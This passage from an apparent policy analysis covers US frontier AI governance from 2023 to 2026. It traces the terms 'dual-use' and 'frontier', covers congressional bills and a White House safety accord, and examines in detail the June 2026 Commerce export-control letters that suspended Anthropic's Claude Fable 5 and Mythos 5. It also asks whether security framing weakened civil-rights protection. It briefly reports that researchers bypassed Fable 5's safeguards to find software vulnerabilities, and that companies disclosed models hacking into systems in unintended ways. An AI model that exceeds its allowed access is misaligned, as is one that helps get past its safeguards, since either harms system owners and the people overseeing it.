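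Two episodes are limited evidence of a standing system, and Conner repeats the same argument in Lawfare, so that article is not independent confirmation. Still, the White House could answer many of the questions by publishing the framework, and it has chosen not to.

The dispute also shows that the parties' shared fears have not produced agreement on what a President may do. Republicans had called Biden's written reports overreach, and now a liberal think tank was accusing a Republican President of exceeding his powers. Only some of this is ordinary partisanship. Conner accepts that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a statute. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure and court review.

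### Congress and the companies in 2026

Members of Congress tried to write such a statute. At the time of the June order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had a draft of a Great American AI Act, which Khan (2026) describes as bipartisan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The draft's subjects include transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee vote on another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and for new language in it on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

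By early September, senators from both parties were close to introducing an AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care", the legal term for taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

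That last provision can divide people who agree about the danger, because a senator might want federal power to block a model but refuse to give up state laws to get it. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

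The administration preferred an agreement with the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
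- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed such incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

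The accord resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023 but is more specific about who inside and outside a company should check the work. The resemblance is probably the best sign that the two administrations shared a remedy as well as a concern, though it was the remedy that required the least of Congress and the companies.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". "Super Intelligence", or "SI", became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). That is why NIST's November draft on measuring uplift has "SI" in its title. The accord nevertheless refers to "frontier models", so that term survived the renaming of AI.

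### From "dual-use" to "frontier"

"Dual-use foundation model" was already losing ground while Biden was President. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, referred to "so-called 'dual-use' foundation models" in its response to NTIA's request for comment. It also used the plainer "open foundation models", which NTIA's request had offered (CDT 2024). Biden's national security memorandum on AI that October defined "frontier AI model" and used it for most purposes, but kept the older term for the guidance the AI Safety Institute was writing under the 2023 order.

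States also chose the term "frontier." California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed that December with a law on frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

California's SB 53 keeps the order's compute threshold and most of the dangers it listed, but drops the term "dual-use." It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it defines "catastrophic risk" separately. The ways a model could cause a catastrophe include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's or user's control. These are close to the three examples in section 3(k) of the order.

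| Proposal or law | Sponsor | Name for the models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, September 2023 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sophisticated general-purpose models | Licence |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Biden (D) | Dual-use foundation models | Compulsory reports |
| Framework, April 2024 | Romney, Moran (R), Reed (D), King (I) | Frontier models | Licence |
| SB 53, September 2025 | California | Frontier models | Published safety plans, incident reports |
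| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Advanced AI systems | Compulsory federal testing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Trump (R) | Covered frontier models | Voluntary access before release |

"Frontier" means only that a model is among the most capable, so lawmakers have to state separately which dangers they fear, and nobody has to prove that a model could help a terrorist before calling it a frontier model. But a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 keeps the legal category from moving but, like the 2023 order's parameter floor, leaves out small models that are dangerous.

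No official seems to have explained the change. Companies and researchers had usually said "frontier" before the order, so it was the obvious word to go back to. Trump's officials also had little reason to keep a label introduced in his predecessor's order, which they had attacked for a year. The 2023 label probably failed to spread for both reasons, and the first would have applied under a President of either party.

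The idea behind the label is still in use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, opens by saying that models that could help cure deadly diseases can also help someone develop biological weapons. This is the benefit-misuse sense of "dual-use", although the term does not appear in the text. The proposal would treat AI the way the United States treats "nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems". Because it names no author or party, it is not evidence that the parties agree.

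Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It would be modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as bank examiners do at large banks, and would have full access to facilities and models. They would deal only with national security, not "content moderation or business decisions".

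Applying stronger safeguards to more dangerous models is sensible, and a published scale would be easier to dispute than the NSA's secret threshold. The analogy is weakest on measurement. An inspector can weigh nuclear material, and biologists usually know which pathogen they are storing. To rate an AI model, examiners would have to know how much it helps someone do harm. Trials so far have measured this poorly for biology and rather better for software.

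## What happened when export controls reached AI models themselves?

Five days before President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the Commerce Department added AI models to its Control List of dual-use exports for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on January 15, 2025, dealt mostly with how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also created entry 4E091 for the weights of what BIS called closed-weight dual-use AI models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies.

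The exemption for published weights followed from the old exclusion for published information. BIS also left out closed models less powerful than the best open model, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. The rule covered only the weights, so an engineer in Dubai could still have used a controlled model over the internet.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Some lawyers writing in June 2026 treated the rule as already gone, but the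 entry for model weights was apparently still in the regulations, unenforced, when Commerce next tried to control a model.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

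On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

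Early accounts of the reason differ. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named a legal category of risk without giving the facts behind it. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government had heard about it.

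The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass gave people a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Anthropic wrote that Commerce would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the June 12 standard to every company.

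Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and reported that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so government testers could repeat the comparison.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

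In a third letter, dated June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1, when Fable 5 returned to the public. The controls lasted eighteen days, though news reports give lengths ranging from two to three weeks for the episode.

Anthropic made changes in return. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. So a compulsory measure ended in an arrangement much like the voluntary one in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the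 first letter.

### Had anyone identified the models as an emerging technology?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies". The section allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is necessary, so the form of Lutnick's letter was not the problem.

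The harder question is whether the government had ever identified these models, or any class that includes them, as an emerging technology. Section 4817 calls for several agencies to take part in that decision and for public comment. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, on what basis he could bypass it. The twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also include whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic.

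Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-offs that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 has its own procedure for deciding what counts as an emerging technology. The government could cite the bureau's 2018 request for comments on AI, but that request covered the entire field and led only to the control on mapping software.

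### Can a rule about named countries cover the world?

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section to control access by every foreign person in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, calls the choice of section odd, partly because Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses the models would serve.

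The government's best argument here is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under another name or from another country, and a helper in a third country could pass on the model's output. A risk from China can therefore justify a licence requirement for some other countries, but it is much harder to justify one for all of them. In its November 2026 rule on chips, BIS named five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The June letter, by contrast, applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew.

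A narrower order would have been easier to defend in court, but it might have done less because people can disguise their location online.

### Is a model "technology"?

A model counts as technology under the 2018 Act only if it is information "necessary" (the regulations use "required") to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. A general-purpose model helps with many tasks but is necessary for few of them, so the breadth that the 2023 order required of a dual-use foundation model makes it harder for a model to meet this definition.

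Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. He thinks export controls fit the weights best, since anyone who has the weights has the model itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards.

Some model outputs might also fall under export controls. If a model writes instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could be "information necessary" to use the tool, and sending them to a foreigner could be an export. This argument seems sound for particular outputs, but it justifies a ban on the whole model only if the filters are so unreliable that the company can't separate dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that unreliable.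 Lutnick's letter also covered the models by name, not a class of outputs.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, a licence is required only if somebody exports it or releases it to a foreign person. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology.

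Commerce could reply that access does transfer the technology through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. This is a persuasive reading of the existing rules but a weaker argument about what the rules should be, because someone who distils a model can acquire many of its abilities without reconstructing the original. However, distillation takes very heavy use, which a company can look for in its records, so it is a weak reason to cut off a student in Toronto.

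The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is useful evidence of that but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to clarify a power that an agency may already have. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, aimed at foreigners who rent American chips through the cloud. Its sponsors also thought that existing controls did not deal adequately with remote access, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

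The objection about remote access seems the strongest of those raised against the June 12 letter, because it rests on what BIS itself had told exporters for seventeen years. An agency can change its position, but BIS had not published any reasons for doing so.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, who lost access along with everyone else. It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026), and that no existing export classification covers access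 to models in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

Legion had good reason to choose those arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A plaintiff therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion also invoked the emergency powers statute's protection for "informational materials". That protection would matter mainly if the government fell back on that statute, because Lutnick had cited the 2018 Act.

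Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The court seems not to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* as of early December 2026. The government could argue that the withdrawal leaves nothing to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce never gave up the power and might use it again, and Kessler's testimony would support that answer. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If the court dismisses the case, the question of whether the controls were lawful will stay open, much as the constitutional question about encryption code did after Daniel Bernstein's suit.

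### A service with millions of users

The critics' practical objection is that export controls were designed for shipped goods. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that officials can track by serial number. This is a fair criticism of controls on software that people copy. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model is different because customers use it remotely and never hold a copy. The company's servers are a very effective chokepoint. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, and no customs service could cut off access to a chip that quickly.

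It was difficult to cut off only foreign users. A seller of machine tools has a few hundred foreign customers and time to check each one, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic would have needed to know users' nationality as well as their location, because the licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider how they would establish users' nationality. A consumer service would probably have to ask all its users, including Americans, for identity documents.

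Controlling a named item was also a poor match for the danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards, but Mythos 5 became available again first. Lutnick's decision makes sense if what matters is who is using the model and which safeguards limit their access to its abilities. The 2023 order's definition covered models regardless of their safeguards, whereas the June 2026 dispute was entirely about safeguards.

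Supporters of the order think export controls suit frontier models in principle. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government, writing that controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model is "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern". This is the civil-military sense of "dual-use", and it suits a model that can both repair and attack computer networks. The order was also faster than a public rule, and if the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said, waiting for a rule could have given attackers months. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, makes such assessments. The government has not published an evaluation that would let anyone check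 this, and Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Other critics objected more to the procedure than to the idea of control. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) argues that Commerce acted before officials had set thresholds under Trump's own June 2 order. Just Security says BIS has regularly used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, often ahead of a public rule, but had never used them on this scale. It also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been fighting since February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating Commerce's action. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to one company can't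 be the whole explanation.

William Reinsch, who ran export administration at Commerce in the 1990s, is less sure that anyone has a good answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that loose controls let dangerous technology reach adversaries, while strict ones push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. He says this happened with high-performance computers and encryption, among other things. He also doubts that better safeguards will solve the problem, because "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix". His warning about substitutes applies especially to a service that can be cut off suddenly, since foreign hospitals and banks have to plan for losing access even if it is later restored.

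### What BIS controlled next

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have imposed a licence requirement on any other AI model by early December 2026. Its November rule dealt with remote access to chips. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such firms later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The rule is meant to keep firms from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

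| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 letters | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Unpublished weights of models above 10^26 operations, and chips | Two named models, including their use | Advanced chips |
| Who was affected | Foreign recipients, with an exception for close allies | Every foreign person | Data centres serving firms from China and similar countries; buyers in five more countries |
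| Form | Published rule | Private letters | Published rule |
| In force | Never enforced | June 12 to 30, 2026 | From November 19, 2026 |

In November BIS required a licence to ship the chips and made the licence depend on who would use them. It did not say that using a computer remotely is itself an export. Its lawyers may have doubted the theory behind the June letter, or BIS may have wanted to control computing power and chosen chips as the easiest way to do it.

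The same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's requirements for model weights, so the Control List seems to have no entry written for AI models. BIS could create one. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category for items not yet classified, where BIS put the mapping software in 2020. Officials would then have to publish a technical description of the models that worry them, and developers could check their own models against it. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

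## Did the term push consumer and civil-rights harms aside?

Critics of AI policy have complained since 2023 that talk of catastrophe crowds out discussion of the harms people already suffer from ordinary AI. Applied to the term "dual-use", the complaint would be that the White House defined the models it wanted to regulate by their security risks, and so drew legal force, money and attention away from fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe products and harm to workers. That would be true only if consumers and workers ended up with less protection than they would have had otherwise, which doesn't follow merely from security getting the larger share of those resources.

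The best-known version of this criticism comes from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of the AI industry. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that in policy fights, concerns about existential risk "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. The institute would be a likely supporter of the charge against the term "dual-use", but its own criticism is broader and blames talk of human extinction instead. It also praises the 2023 order for its rules on the government's own use of AI. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* adds that "technically framed bias" can be as remote from people's lives as existential risk.

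### The rest of the order

The opening paragraph of the 2023 executive order on AI mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs before national security. Four later sections deal with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts the duties in each section that required a specific product, such as a report or guidelines. Those four sections had 28 in total, and the section on safety and security had 27.

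Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) used a looser definition, found 150 requirements, and listed equity and civil rights among the subjects with the most. However, 90 percent of the safety requirements had a deadline, compared with 64 percent of those on civil rights and 50 percent of those on workers and on privacy. Stanford's researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out a much higher share of the tasks with deadlines in earlier AI orders than of those without.

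A count of duties also says nothing about whom they bound. The table sorts the main ones by their effect on private companies.

| Concern | Who had to act | New duty on private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation models and large computing clusters | Developers and owners of clusters | Compulsory reports |
| Foreigners training large models on American cloud services | Commerce, by proposing rules | Compulsory reports once the rules were final |
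| Dangerous synthetic DNA | Agencies that fund research | Screening, as a condition of federal research money |
| Bias in hiring | Labor Department | None; guidance for federal contractors |
| Bias in housing and lending | Housing department; two financial regulators "encouraged" | None; guidance |
| Fraud and threats to privacy | Independent regulators "encouraged" | None |
| Unsafe AI in health care | Health department | None; a task force, strategies and a safety programme |
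| Surveillance and job losses at work | Labor Department | None; best practices and guidance on wage law |
| Government purchases of personal data | White House budget office | None; a review of agencies' practices |
| Harm from the government's own AI | All major agencies | None directly; minimum safeguards bound the agencies |

So the order did impose binding requirements where security was at stake. A law-firm alert on JD Supra called the reporting duty for dual-use foundation models one of the order's "most notable, and binding" parts. In an April 2024 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), four senators described the order's response to catastrophic risk as focused on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

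It is less clear that the "dual-use" label determined which provisions were compulsory. The cloud provisions were compulsory but never used the term. Most of the 27 security duties bound no company and only required an agency to write guidelines, run a pilot or commission a study. The compulsory provisions all relied on statutes that a President could use without going back to Congress. Those statutes, the Defense Production Act and the emergency powers law, both concern national security. President Biden had no equivalent statute for demanding test results from the maker of a tenant-screening program.

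Biden could have asked for somewhat more from the companies that did have to report. The order's definition of red-teaming, in the Federal Register, includes testing for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the interim list of tests that companies had to report on did not include tests for discrimination.

Adding discrimination to the order's definition would probably have helped few people. The software that ranks job applicants or sets credit limits is usually far smaller than the tens of billions of parameters the definition required. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target uses and their effects, and rely on technical proxies sparingly. By that reasoning, regulators should not rely on reports about the discriminatory outputs of the five largest language models to find biased landlords.

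### What regulators did with their own powers

"None" in the table makes the consumer provisions look weaker than they were, because the agencies they mentioned already had statutes to enforce. In December 2023, seven weeks after the order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The commission said the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The dual-use provisions only required reports, so officials could not have used them to impose a comparable penalty on a developer.

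Other agencies made binding rules. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices fell under an existing ban on artificial voices. That spring the health department told hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the software they use for decisions about patients. Six financial regulators then required mortgage lenders to control the quality of automated home valuations, including their compliance with discrimination law. Some of this work had begun before the order, so the order didn't cause all of it. But agencies issued these rules during the fifteen months when the term was in official use, which suggests that it didn't weaken the legal force of consumer protection.

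The limited evidence on funding does not support the claim either. Congress gave the new AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024. The FTC's budget that year was about $426 million, although that covered all its work, including antitrust. Nobody seems to have shown that money moved from consumer and civil-rights work to AI safety.

Attention is harder to measure. The Senate held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023, which led to a report. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary on that report, says that existential risk took up at most part of the last two forums, while everyday harms had three to themselves. The writer thinks catastrophic risk deserved more, so he had no reason to understate it. Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London alongside a British summit on extreme risks. She spoke of "additional threats that also demand our action",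 meaning harms from faulty and discriminatory systems. AI Now quotes the speech as a counterpoint to the summit. The speech also suggests that people in the White House knew extreme risks could push these harms aside and were trying to prevent that.

### After January 2025

The two halves of the order fared very differently after President Trump revoked it. His administration kept testing models for security risks through a renamed institute and later gave the National Security Agency a role in the testing. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the administration as "dragged, kicking and screaming" towards supervising the release of frontier models.

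The federal government, by contrast, cut back its civil-rights work on AI. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its guidance on AI and job discrimination off its website. That April, Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. Under that doctrine, an employer's test can be discriminatory if it excludes far more women than men for no good business reason, even if it treats everyone alike on paper. The doctrine matters for AI because a company that buys a hiring model rarely intends to exclude anyone, and a plaintiff who has to prove intent will usually lose.

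The agencies followed through in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

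The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, eliminated or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending regulation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the change on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit challenging the change.

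The July 2025 AI Action Plan included security tests for frontier models, but it also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to AI risk. The plan also called for a review of the FTC's earlier AI investigations. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI service could write fake customer reviews.

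Some consumer protection continued, though. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect children, and it kept bringing cases over false claims about AI products. The rules on the government's own use of AI also partly survived. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* notes that the administration rescinded the budget office's 2024 memo on the subject. Its April 2025 replacement still requires testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when an agency uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people, but it drops the language about algorithmic discrimination. AI Now thinks the new memos do little for accountability and mainly speed up purchases.

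The losses in consumer and civil-rights work came after the White House had dropped the security label, and they were concentrated in discrimination law. Work on fraud and harm to children fared better. If the label had caused the losses, consumer and civil-rights work would probably have shrunk together while the label was in use.

### Other explanations

The change of administration best explains this pattern. Officials applied the same view of disparate impact to bus routes, school discipline and mortgages, most of which have nothing to do with AI. They would presumably have done the same if the term "dual-use foundation models" had never existed. The CFPB's setbacks also affected all of its work. Michigan Public (2025) reported that its acting director, Russell Vought, told all staff in February 2025 to "stop performing any work tasks". That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's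 funding by nearly half.

The president's limited authority over independent regulators explains some of the difference in 2023. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out these regulators, which include the FTC and the CFPB, and Biden only "encouraged" them to act. American Action Forum's *The Administration's View of Its Ability to Direct Independent Agencies* explains that the leaders of independent agencies have had more protection from dismissal than cabinet secretaries, which gives a president less direct control over them.

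That restraint was partly Biden's choice, since he accepted the usual limits on presidential power over independent agencies and so could only ask them for stronger protection. Trump rejected those limits in an order of February 18, 2025, claiming the power to supervise the agencies and set standards for their performance (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies*, 2025), but he had no interest in providing stronger protection. The privacy group EPIC (2025) condemned the order as illegal and said it endangered the agencies' work for consumers.

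The evidence for lobbying as an explanation is mixed. AI companies did fight regulation, but AI Now's main example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Much of the industry opposed it, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote against it, and the governor vetoed it. So lobbyists were not simply offering safety rules to avoid consumer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses a more direct way security concerns can harm consumers, through the argument that any regulation will make the United States lose its technological lead over China. That argument has been very common since 2025. It does not depend on the term "dual-use", and people can use it just as well against security testing.

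One proposal came close to trading state consumer protections for federal audits. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind while freezing state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected at once. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about dangerous AI, and the freeze could suspend state rules on frontier models as well as rules on bias. Members of Congress can also override local powers without mentioning catastrophe. In November the AI Now Institute objected to a bill on affordability and jobs in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American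 Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), saying it would remove the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies.

The last explanation is that these harms needed new law less urgently. Fraud, biased lending and unpaid work were illegal whatever software a company used, whereas nothing in 2023 required a developer to tell the government that its model could help someone make a pathogen. This is a good reason for the order's drafters to have used their one compulsory power where they did. It is less reassuring about what happened later, because the existing laws protect people only if someone enforces them.

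Private lawsuits fill part of the gap. Workers and tenants can still bring disparate-impact cases if agencies stop doing so, because agencies can't repeal the statutes that allow them. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. Mobley said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software without success. However, most applicants rejected by a screening program never learn that it rejected them, so they have no evidence to bring to a lawyer.

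### State laws and the Take It Down Act

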